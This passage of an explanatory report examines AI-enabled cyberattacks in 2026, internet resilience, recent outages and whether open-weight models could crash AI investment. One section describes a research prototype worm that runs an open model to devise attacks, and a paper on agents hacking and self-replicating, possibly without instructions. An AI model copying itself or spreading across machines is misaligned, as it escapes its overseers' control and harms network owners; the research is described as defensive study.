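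Some attackers also use closed models. The NCSC said that attackers combine tools of this kind with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026)). In September, US agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American models and hide who sent them (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026)). The agencies were mainly concerned with Chinese AI companies that copy American models, but attackers could use these resellers just as easily. Amazon found attackers who stole access keys from paying AI customers and used them to run the search for more keys.

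Attackers were also using agents before GLM-5.3 came out. In June, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a group with suspected links to China that had used an agent against technology companies in Asia. In the week Z.ai announced its delay, the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source agents. If the number of such attacks was already growing, some of the autumn rise would have happened without any new model.

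Part of the increase could also come from changes in reporting, since more victims look for signs of AI, and find them, after an agency publishes a warning. In Japan, a single break-in at a shared supplier can also oblige hundreds of its customers to file separate reports. The NCSC's annual figures would allow a fairer comparison. In the year to August 31, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The phrase "marked rise" does not show how far above that level the autumn was.

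Attacks that use AI agents probably increased in autumn 2026. Agencies in several countries reported the increase, and investigators examined the tools. The evidence that GLM-5.3 was the main cause is weak.

### Counting vulnerabilities

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had also passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

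The number of flaws that attackers exploit has about doubled, from fewer than 700 to 1,400, because the share exploited has stayed at 1.4 percent while the total number of flaws has grown to 100,000. Defenders have to deal with more exploited flaws and pick them out of a list that is twice as long.

The doubling does not measure damage, though. A flaw used against a single company counts the same as one used against a million home routers. Investigators can also record only the attacks they notice, and attackers may still exploit flaws that entered the list in November. Some of the new flaws probably matter less than the old ones, because AI finds minor bugs that no human would have bothered to report.

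The vulnerability figures also don't cover most of the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used automated tools to look for systems that were open to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. They didn't use new flaws or known ones that victims had failed to patch. A firm might once have left an old server online for years with the password "admin" without being attacked, but an agent can find it within minutes.

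This kind of attack has no patch gap because the server's owner can change the password the same afternoon, without waiting for a developer to write a fix. The attack also requires a much less capable model than breaking into Firefox does, which may be why attackers chose cheap models over the most capable ones.

### What the attacks have done so far

Most of the known damage is stolen data and unauthorised access. In one campaign with ARTEX, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial companies. In another, they broke into the systems of customers of ConnectWise, which sells backup services, and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 downstream organisations, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). In some intrusions, attackers gained administrator access less than three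 hours after choosing a target.

The attackers' speed lets them hit many victims at once. The security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese group used ARTEX to break into about 140 targets in 11 days. According to a New York Times report that Lianhe Zaobao summarises, US officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used the same program in recent break-ins at government systems. The affected systems included an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's national crime database and systems at the Department of Agriculture. China denies involvement, and the extent of the break-ins is unclear.

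The NCSC reported that some attacks had also made services unavailable. On the scale of disruption, crisis and collapse, these are disruptions, though a long loss of the crime database would be serious for the police. None of the agencies described a core service that stayed down across a country. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expects AI attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028 and thinks AI will mostly expand familiar methods rather than find new kinds of flaw.

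Attackers therefore have a greater advantage over badly protected organisations, while the best-protected software has become harder to break into, except in the days or weeks after each fix is released. Organisations with weak passwords and old servers were already falling behind attackers before 2026, and they now have far less time to fix those weaknesses.

Recovery may also be getting harder. The Legal 500 warns that the firms that investigate and repair break-ins can run short of staff during a surge, leaving some victims to wait for help. If 140 organisations need the same few hundred specialists in the same fortnight, each repair takes longer, even if the attacks are no worse.

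## Whether attacks could bring down the internet as a whole

The second half of premise 4 is that the internet's infrastructure fails. For that to happen, attackers would have to disable something most of the internet depends on, and do it faster than engineers could repair or replace it.

### What a website depends on

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, connected by cables and routers, the machines that forward data towards its destination. Routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, so if a cable breaks, they can usually find another path within minutes. Places with few cables may not have one. A volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, and most of the country had little or no internet for about five weeks.

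False routing information can do as much harm as a broken cable. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally told other networks to send YouTube's traffic its way. Much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours.

The patient's browser also has to look up the website's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). At the top of that system are 13 root servers, each of which is a group of machines. There are nearly 2,000 of these machines in all, spread across many countries. Other servers keep copies of the root servers' answers for up to two days, so even an attack that disabled every root server would take a while to affect most people. The system is more concentrated lower down, because many large websites pay the same few companies to answer requests for their addresses.

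The hospital's website probably runs on a computer rented from a cloud provider. The hospital may also pay a content network such as Cloudflare to store copies of its pages close to readers and filter out attacks. According to The Week's *Blackouts*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 60 percent of the cloud-computing market. Each has data centres in many places, so a fire in one building does limited damage. The software that manages the data centres is a greater weakness, because one mistake in it can affect all of them.

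Finally, the website runs on software that millions of other sites also use. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. One full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintain PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

The physical parts of the internet are spread out, but the software and the companies that run it are concentrated. Software is quicker to repair, though, since an engineer can often reverse a bad update within hours, while a ship may need weeks to mend a cable.

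### How much damage a network can absorb

According to CircleID's *The Fragile Network*, the common belief that the US military designed the internet to survive a nuclear war is a myth, and it has encouraged people to think the network can keep working through extensive damage. Network theory gives a more exact idea of how much damage the internet could withstand.

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. In a very large network whose links join nodes at random, with an average of k links per node, a node reached by following a link has, on average, k other links. If a share p of the nodes fails at random, about k(1 − p) of those links still lead to a working node. While that number is above 1, the paths keep branching and a connected core spans the network. Below 1, every path soon ends, so the core disappears when p reaches 1 − 1/k. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field,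 gives the same formula. With an average of four links per node, the core disappears when 75 percent of the nodes have failed.

Most users would be offline well before that. If half the nodes in the same network fail, about 80 percent of the surviving nodes still belong to the core, or 40 percent of the original network. If 70 percent fail, the core contains only about 9 percent of the original network, although the network still counts as connected under the theory.

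Many real networks also have hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest. In 2000, Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived a more general threshold, 1 − 1/(κ − 1), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, where κ is the average of the squared number of links per node divided by the average number of links. Squaring gives hubs a lot of weight. If one node in a hundred has 100 links and all the others have two, κ is about 35 and the threshold is 97 percent. For a network like the internet, Cohen and colleagues calculated that more than 99 percent of nodes would have to fail at random to break it apart.

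Attackers can choose their targets, though. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, also from 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated random and targeted losses on a map of 6,209 networks that made up the internet. Removing 2.5 percent of the networks at random did not change the average distance between the rest, but removing the 2.5 percent with the most links more than tripled it. When they removed about 3 percent of the networks, again those with the most links, the map broke into fragments. That was fewer than 200 networks.

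This result suggested that disabling the internet's most connected routers could break it apart. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that these routers are not at its core. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so engineers combine traffic onto a small number of them. The core therefore consists of fast routers with few links, and the routers with many links are at the edge, where losing one disconnects only the local users.

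Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks that matched node for node in number of links. One had its hubs in the middle, and the other resembled Abilene, a real backbone that joined American universities through 11 cities. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic. Even after heavy damage, it outperformed the undamaged network with central hubs.

The two sides were partly describing different maps. Each node on Albert and colleagues' map is a whole company's network. *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* also finds a map of this kind "extremely fragile" to the loss of its most connected nodes. But such a node can represent a carrier with equipment in dozens of cities, which an attacker can't remove by cutting one cable. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* argues that physical attacks on such a node are largely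 meaningless for this reason.

A software mistake can still take an entire network offline. In July 2022, a faulty change to the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Debit payments failed across the country because the payment network, Interac, relied on Rogers, but the rest of the internet kept working.

Doyle and colleagues thought the internet's real weakness was parts that "fail on", meaning that they keep running but misbehave, for example by spreading a worm, flooding other machines with traffic or advertising false routes. Engineers designed the internet to cope with machines that disappear, and it copes much less well with these failures. Most of the attacks that AI makes easier are of this kind. The reassuring half of their argument is about routers, but much of today's concentration is in cloud services that barely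 existed in 2005.

### Worms and outages since 1988

Attackers caused three of the shocks in the table below, and mistakes caused the rest. The Amazon and Microsoft cloud outages of October 2025 led campaigners to ask US regulators to investigate the cloud market, according to CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*.

| Shock | Cause | Reach | Duration | Cost | Recovery |
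|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | A student's experiment that copied itself far more than intended | Roughly 6,000 of 60,000 connected computers | A few days | Estimates from $100,000 to $10 million | Universities shared fixes; some sites disconnected until they had them |
| Dyn, October 2016 | Hacked cameras and home routers flooded a DNS company with traffic | Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and others, mainly in the US and Europe | Several waves within one day | No reliable total | Dyn filtered the traffic |
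| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military malware, spread through Ukrainian tax software | Ukraine first, then multinational companies in dozens of countries | Hours to spread, weeks to repair | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Companies rebuilt their systems from backups |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Update withdrawn in 78 minutes; repairs took up to ten days or so | $5.4 billion for large US companies, by one insurer's estimate | Staff repaired many machines by hand |
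| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Bug in the software that manages the addresses of a database service | Signal, Starbucks and many others that relied on data centres in Virginia | 15 hours | No reliable total | Engineers restored the addresses, then the services that needed them |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Mistaken change to the settings of its content network | Microsoft's own services and its customers' websites | About eight hours | No reliable total | Engineers went back to earlier settings |
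| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file doubled in size and crashed the system | ChatGPT, a New Jersey transit app and many other services | About three hours for most traffic, six in all | No reliable total | Engineers replaced the file with an older version |

Wider outages don't necessarily last longer. The cloud failures affected more services than the Morris worm did, but ended within a day because a few engineers could fix the fault in one place. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike fault took longer to recover from because people had to repair or rebuild machines one at a time.

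NotPetya also nearly made recovery much harder for Maersk, the shipping company, by wiping almost every copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a local power cut had taken it offline before the attack. With that copy, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

All seven shocks ended, which is somewhat reassuring, but such a list can only include shocks that its writer survived. It is therefore better evidence of how repair works than of how bad the next shock could be.

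### The PHP flaw of October 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two flaws in PHP that let an attacker take full control of a server, and PHP's developers released an emergency fix on October 21, 2026. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that at least one of the flaws affected every version from the previous ten years. Most of the world's websites needed the same fix on the same day, which made this a severe test of the internet's shared software.

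Amazon recorded an attempt to use one of the flaws on October 17, four days before the announcement. Several governments took websites offline as a precaution, and Cloudflare began filtering out attacks on its customers' sites. By October 26, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

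Very few of those attempts seem to have worked. Two weeks after the fix, about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, but investigators had found no large-scale compromise, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱*. In the most serious known campaign, attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

Small differences between servers gave them some protection. The attack corrupts a server's memory, and the layout of that memory depends on the version of PHP, its extensions and the website's code. An exploit that works on one server therefore usually fails on another. The attackers in one campaign found about 19,000 devices but targeted only 240.

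AI could remove much of that protection. In *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron reports that frontier models adapted an exploit to a new server in hours, but the open models it tried could not. If open-weight models keep their present lag on hacking, they could reach this level in the first half of 2027. Many of the 29 million servers may still be vulnerable then, since 73 percent of PHP installations were already running versions that no longer received routine support.

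An attacker who controlled millions of websites would not control the cables or routers that carry internet traffic. The larger danger would be that the attacker could use the sites' servers to flood other targets with traffic. Web servers have much faster connections than the cheap cameras and home routers that made up most of Mirai, the network of hacked devices behind the Dyn attack.

Other shared parts of the internet also turned out to have serious flaws that autumn. LBC's *AI uncovers Linux bug leaving millions of devices ‘critically vulnerable’ to hackers* reports that an unreleased version of Claude found one in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the cloud. In a test, the model used the flaw to take full control of servers in under an hour without a password. In October, the certificate company eMudhra blocked eight stolen or exposed keys. Browsers rely on certificates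 to check that a website is genuine, so a criminal with such a key could impersonate a bank. Hacktron reports no confirmed misuse.

A second Linux flaw, NoisyTCP, lets outsiders crash a server without breaking into it. iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years* reports that rented virtual machines of a common type crashed within two minutes, while a quiet physical server lasted about 14 hours. A crashed server can restart, so an attacker would have to keep crashing it, causing repeated outages rather than permanent damage. The owner can end the attack by installing the fix.

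### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP fix, a series of failures looked to many people like the start of a collapse. On November 11, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours and left more than 80 percent of the service's gateway servers unresponsive, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). On November 13, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the US for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. Bank transfers at JPMorgan Chase ran late on November 16. The next day, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages.

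TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports that, by one researcher's calculation, the week's technology outages were the worst sequence since August 2013. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft added that AI agents had not caused its outage. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98%" certain that there had been no attack.

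Companies and governments gave specific and different explanations for the failures, though they have reasons to play down an attack. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix, Apple blamed an internal update, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and officials traced the aviation failure to old networking equipment. Nothing made public so far suggests a common attacker. Large companies also share cloud providers, DNS and certificates, so their failures can coincide more often than those of separate systems would.

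AI may have contributed indirectly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that installing fixes after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The NSA described its outage as a problem during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with his account. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that a few months earlier, security teams would have spent longer testing updates and introduced them gradually.

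Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers and receives an urgent fix that, unknown to anyone, stops them from restarting. Trying the fix on 100 servers first would limit the loss to those 100, instead of all 10,000. But a day of testing leaves the other 9,900 open to attack for that day, and after the PHP alert many operators would have found that hard to justify. Testing also misses some faults, as when Microsoft had been installing its network fix since the summer and the defect appeared only in November.

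Rushed fixes could therefore cause many outages without any attacker. These should be easier to repair than outages caused by attacks, because operators know what they changed and nobody is trying to undo the repair. In the November outages, service mostly returned within hours, and the longest outage lasted about a day. They were temporary disruptions, although the transportation secretary put the cost of the aviation failure alone in the billions of dollars.

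### AI programs that spread by themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The Morris worm and NotPetya each used a fixed set of methods, which defenders could study and block. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* described a worm that works out a new attack for each machine. Researchers led by a laboratory at the University of Toronto built and tested it on an isolated network. They have not released it, and they left technical details out of the paper.

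The worm carries an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. It runs the model on infected machines that have such a chip, and smaller infected devices send their queries to those machines. The attacker pays nothing for each new infection and needs no account with an AI company.

The test network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*. Only 44 percent of its attempted attacks succeeded, but it made many attempts at once. It also read public security warnings during the test and used them to create working attacks.

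*Virus, který přemýšlí*, from the Czech outlet Lidovky.cz, points out that the worm took days to reach half of the network, even though every machine had at least one flaw and the network had no active defences. As of June, the outlet knew of no documented case of such a worm in real use. By comparison, the Slammer worm of 2003, which used one fixed method, reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes.

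If the Toronto worm took four days to grow from one machine to 16, it doubled once a day. At that rate it would reach a million machines in 20 days. That leaves time for people to notice, but many organisations take longer than that to install fixes.

The need for chips would slow it down. The test used a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few offices own. Most are in data centres, and they are expensive enough that their owners are likely to notice if somebody else is using them. If one suitable machine has to run the model for hundreds of infected printers and cameras, requests will pile up. This limit will ease as smaller models improve and ordinary computers get better chips.

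A second limit is detection. The prototype did not try to hide, and it relies on publicly known flaws, so existing tools that detect attacks on those flaws should also detect the worm, according to HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers*. A criminal would add some disguise, but copying a model of many gigabytes between machines is hard to hide on a monitored network.

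The formula for failing networks also gives the share of machines that defenders must protect to stop a worm. Suppose each infected machine would infect R others if every machine were vulnerable. The worm dies out once defenders have protected more than 1 − 1/R of the machines, which is 75 percent if R is 4. Two weeks after the PHP fix, owners had protected only about 37 percent of the vulnerable servers, enough to stop a worm only if R were below about 1.6. Faster detection lowers R. If defenders clean each infected machine in half the time, R drops from 4 to 2 and they need to protect just over half of the machines.

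An adaptive worm is harder to stop because it can try many flaws. A single fix, shared worldwide, could block an older worm's main route, but a machine is safe from an adaptive worm only when its owner has fixed every flaw that the worm's model can exploit. Dividing a network into sections also limits the spread, whichever flaws remain, because an infected machine can then reach fewer others.

Someone could release such a worm deliberately, or an AI agent might begin copying itself without instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers both possibilities and expects that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to use self-replicating agents. A worm that depends on stolen computers has to leave them running, and if it shuts down the network or the power supply, it stops its own spread. It could carry instructions to destroy everything on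 a set date, as some older viruses did, but it would have to stay undetected until then.

A self-spreading program is the most plausible way for one attacker to cause many failures at once, and open weights matter more here than in most attacks. The damage would probably resemble a larger NotPetya, with heavy losses in many countries and weeks of rebuilding. The program could cause a collapse only if it also stopped people from rebuilding their systems.

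### What would have to fail together

A collapse would require several layers to fail at once, across at least a whole country, and stay down far longer than any outage in the table. Several cloud providers and the main phone networks would have to fail together, along with their backups, and attackers would have to break back in whenever engineers restored service.

The speed of recovery depends partly on how many people are available to make repairs. Suppose each of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike failure had needed half an hour of a technician's time. 100,000 technicians working eight hours a day would have finished in a little over five days. Microsoft said those computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. If every Windows machine had failed, the same workforce would have needed about a year and a half. Essential services would return much sooner, because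 most people would fix their own computers and technicians would help hospitals and power companies first. But full recovery could still take months if every machine had to be repaired by hand.

An outage can also disable the tools engineers need to repair it. In October 2021, Facebook accidentally withdrew the routes that led to its own DNS servers. Its engineers lost the internal tools they normally used to fix such mistakes, and had trouble getting physical access to the equipment. The outage lasted about six hours. If many providers failed at once, engineers might also lose the email, chat services and online manuals they rely on.

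Electricity matters most because every other layer needs it. Large data centres usually have generators and fuel for a day or more, while many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, is slow. A few power stations that can start without outside electricity provide the power to start others, and operators reconnect customers gradually so that demand doesn't exceed supply. Operators need working communications throughout, so grid companies often keep their own phone or radio links.

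Power grids have recovered from attacks and accidents. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within six hours by driving to substations and operating switches by hand. In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a technical failure, and operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. A grid would stay down for months only if an attack destroyed equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to deliver. Software can damage machines, but damaging them at hundreds of substations with different equipment and manual safety devices is much harder than crashing websites.

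Present evidence suggests that a worldwide collapse of the internet is very unlikely. A collapse in one country is easier to imagine, particularly a small country with two phone companies, one payment network and few engineers. A hostile state could prepare for years, then attack the grid, the phone networks and the backups on the same day. Help from abroad would then matter a great deal, because neighbouring countries would still have working networks, spare equipment and people who knew how to restart a grid.

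## Whether free models could crash AI investment and the economy

The financial half of premise 5 is a crash in AI shares that spreads to the rest of the economy. The argument is that if free, open-weight models became as good as paid ones, AI companies would cut their prices to compete and earn less on each sale. Their shares would fall, and they and their partners would stop building data centres. The losses would then spread to shareholders, lenders and workers.

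### From cheap models to less investment

Miessler's scenario starts with American labs getting customers used to the best AI. The rising valuations of the five or so leading companies then draw money away from everything else. Open models remain 5 to 10 percent worse for a while, then suddenly become as good or better between 2026 and 2028, for the same price or less. Miessler marked most of these steps as done, but not the last one. He expects chip makers such as Nvidia to suffer less than labs that sell only models, because free models run on chips too. He also wonders whether labs have been buying consulting firms so that they have another business if selling models fails.

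Ball is concerned that open-weight models will slow AI development. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because he expects free models to cut the leading labs' profits, and therefore investment in the next generation of models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, agrees that this will delay the most powerful AI, though he still thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will be among the most valuable companies in the world. But he argues that free models speed up AI's spread through the rest of the economy, because nearly every business could adapt one to its own work. Even so, he expects that spread to take a very long time. If he is right, investment at the labs could fall years before the benefits appeared elsewhere, and the economy would be most at risk in between.

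Suppose a lab charges $1.00 for a task that costs 40 cents in chips and electricity. It has 60 cents left for research, staff and profit. A cloud company then runs a free model of the same quality for 50 cents a task, and the lab matches that price. The lab now has 10 cents left per task, so it would have to sell six times as many tasks to cover the same expenses and profit, which would take six times as much computing. The lab could be in serious trouble while data centres were busier than ever. But if lower prices brought in few new customers, nobody would need the extra data centres either.

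Free models may not have to catch up completely to have this effect. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman says that hardly anything ties customers to one AI company. Google won about 90 percent of the search market, but people can easily change chatbots, and can even get instructions from Claude for moving to ChatGPT. Furman compares new models to cars whose top speed has gone from 200 to 1,000 miles an hour, which racing drivers want but almost everyone else can do without. For everyday work, a free model six months behind may be good enough.

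Prices have so far fallen less than this suggests. Moonshot charged less than a third as much for K3 as the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). But *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) put K3's price close to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models, without the deep discount that earlier Chinese models offered. Gordon also reports that Chinese companies made the five most-used models that week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can mix models from different companies. OpenRouter's rankings leave out customers who buy directly from a lab.

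Lower prices would also leave AI customers with more money. If a bank spends $10 million less on AI, the lab's owners lose income, but the bank has $10 million for something else. The economy suffers only if share prices, construction and lending fall faster than customers spend what they save.

### The DeepSeek and Kimi K3 shocks

Free models have alarmed investors at least twice. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Shares in some power companies that hoped to supply data centres fell more than 20 percent. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies,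 lost only 1.5 percent, and the Dow Jones average of 30 companies rose.

Nvidia's stock rose almost 9 percent the next day and had recovered most of the loss by mid-February. It fell again in the spring, when new tariffs hit the whole market, and passed its pre-DeepSeek price in June. The big cloud companies kept building throughout. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, rose to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026.

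Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, fell 7 percent, although the company had just reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell 9 percent. An index of Asian chip companies lost more than 6 percent, according to *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever* (Tolomia, 2026). By early afternoon in New York, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 1 percent. Nvidia was down 1.2 percent, a small loss compared with its fall after DeepSeek.

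The heaviest losses were at two Chinese companies that also release open-weight models. Shares in Z.ai fell by as much as 30 percent and those in MiniMax by as much as 16 percent, so investors evidently saw K3 as a threat to other makers of free models. It is harder to tell how investors expected K3 to affect OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares in July.

K3 wasn't the only reason for the fall in chip shares. They had already lost 12 percent in two days at the start of the month, when investors were moving money from chips to software, according to Constantin's *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (2026). The shares also recovered quickly. Nvidia and the S&P 500 both set records in early October, as HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* reports, less than three months after K3's announcement.

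Both times, investors sold chip shares as soon as a cheap model appeared, but the largest companies kept building and the shares recovered. This is evidence against the later steps of the argument, but only from two cases. Neither model was clearly better than the best closed one, so investors have not yet faced the situation Miessler describes. People who bought Nvidia shares after the DeepSeek fall made a lot of money, which may have encouraged others to buy after K3. Investors might not buy a third time if the labs' revenue were falling.

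### The sell-off of autumn 2026

A much larger fall began in October. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows chip companies traded in the US, closed at 13,217.82 on October 6. It then lost 15.7 percent in eight trading days, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop* reports that the index was at 8,708 by November 25, 34 percent below its October 6 close. Nvidia's share price almost halved before partly recovering. The S&P 500 fell more than 11 percent below its record, but by December 1 it was 5.3 percent below.

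Free models don't seem to have been the main cause of November's fall. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes it to circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other's purchases; the leadership crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and then came back; and the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, which economists expect to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the slide, but the newspaper does not list that as a cause. AI shares rose on the day Amazon released Ergo, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

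Anthropic went public during this sell-off. On November 19 it raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The shares rose 17 percent that day and fell 8.5 percent the next, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, SK Hynix, SanDisk Jump Up To 9% As Chip Stocks Rebound*. They dropped below $83 the following week, then closed at $110.76 on December 1. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Few people would pay that much if they expected free models to destroy Anthropic's profits soon.

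OpenAI's finances are weaker than Anthropic's. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. On December 4, worries about its revenue targets contributed to a 2.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Free models may have taken some of OpenAI's customers, but they also compete with Anthropic, so they don't easily explain why investors are so much keener on Anthropic.

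AI investment could crash even if no free model ever caught up. Jared Bernstein, another economist in the discussion that Krugman published, thinks AI is probably a bubble. By his count, the industry has spent more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans to spend about $6 trillion through 2030. He estimates that it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue to justify that spending, and so far it has a little under $300 billion. Free models make the gap harder to close because they hold prices down.

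Furman is less sure. He called Tesla a bubble in 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000 percent. He also points out that even a small chance of Anthropic taking over much of the economy could justify its current price.

### What the US would lose if the building stopped

American output depends less on data centres than one might expect from the amount spent on them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the boom with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. In the simulation, the extra building had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when combined with the accompanying rise in share prices.

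The main reason is imports. If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP. Furman assumes 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports. Krugman concluded from this that a halt in spending would affect Taiwan and South Korea most, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*.

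In the simulation, if the building stopped and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", and adds that it comes from just one model. In that model, the central bank cuts interest rates when the economy weakens, which helps housing and other investment that high rates have held back. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI itself.

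Van Nieuwerburgh disagrees, and told Columbia Business School that the US would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Much of the disagreement may come from how economists treat imports. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Computer spending contributed 1.7 points of that before subtracting imports but only 0.4 points afterwards, according to calculations by Ernie Tedeschi of the payments company Stripe in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*. Van Nieuwerburgh's claim fits the 1.7-point figure much better.

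Other estimates are closer to Furman's than their headlines suggest. In February, the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed a third of US growth to AI spending and technology shares, according to Edwards (2026) in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*. The economy had grown 2.2 percent in a year, so that third was about 0.7 percentage points. A slowdown in AI spending would reduce growth less than a halt would. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that cutting AI spending by 10 percent a year would take around 0.1 percent off growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026).

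### What a fall in share prices would do to spending

A drop in consumer spending is probably a bigger danger than lost construction. People spend less when their shares lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. If American households lost $10 trillion in a crash and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or almost 1 percent of a GDP of about $34 trillion.

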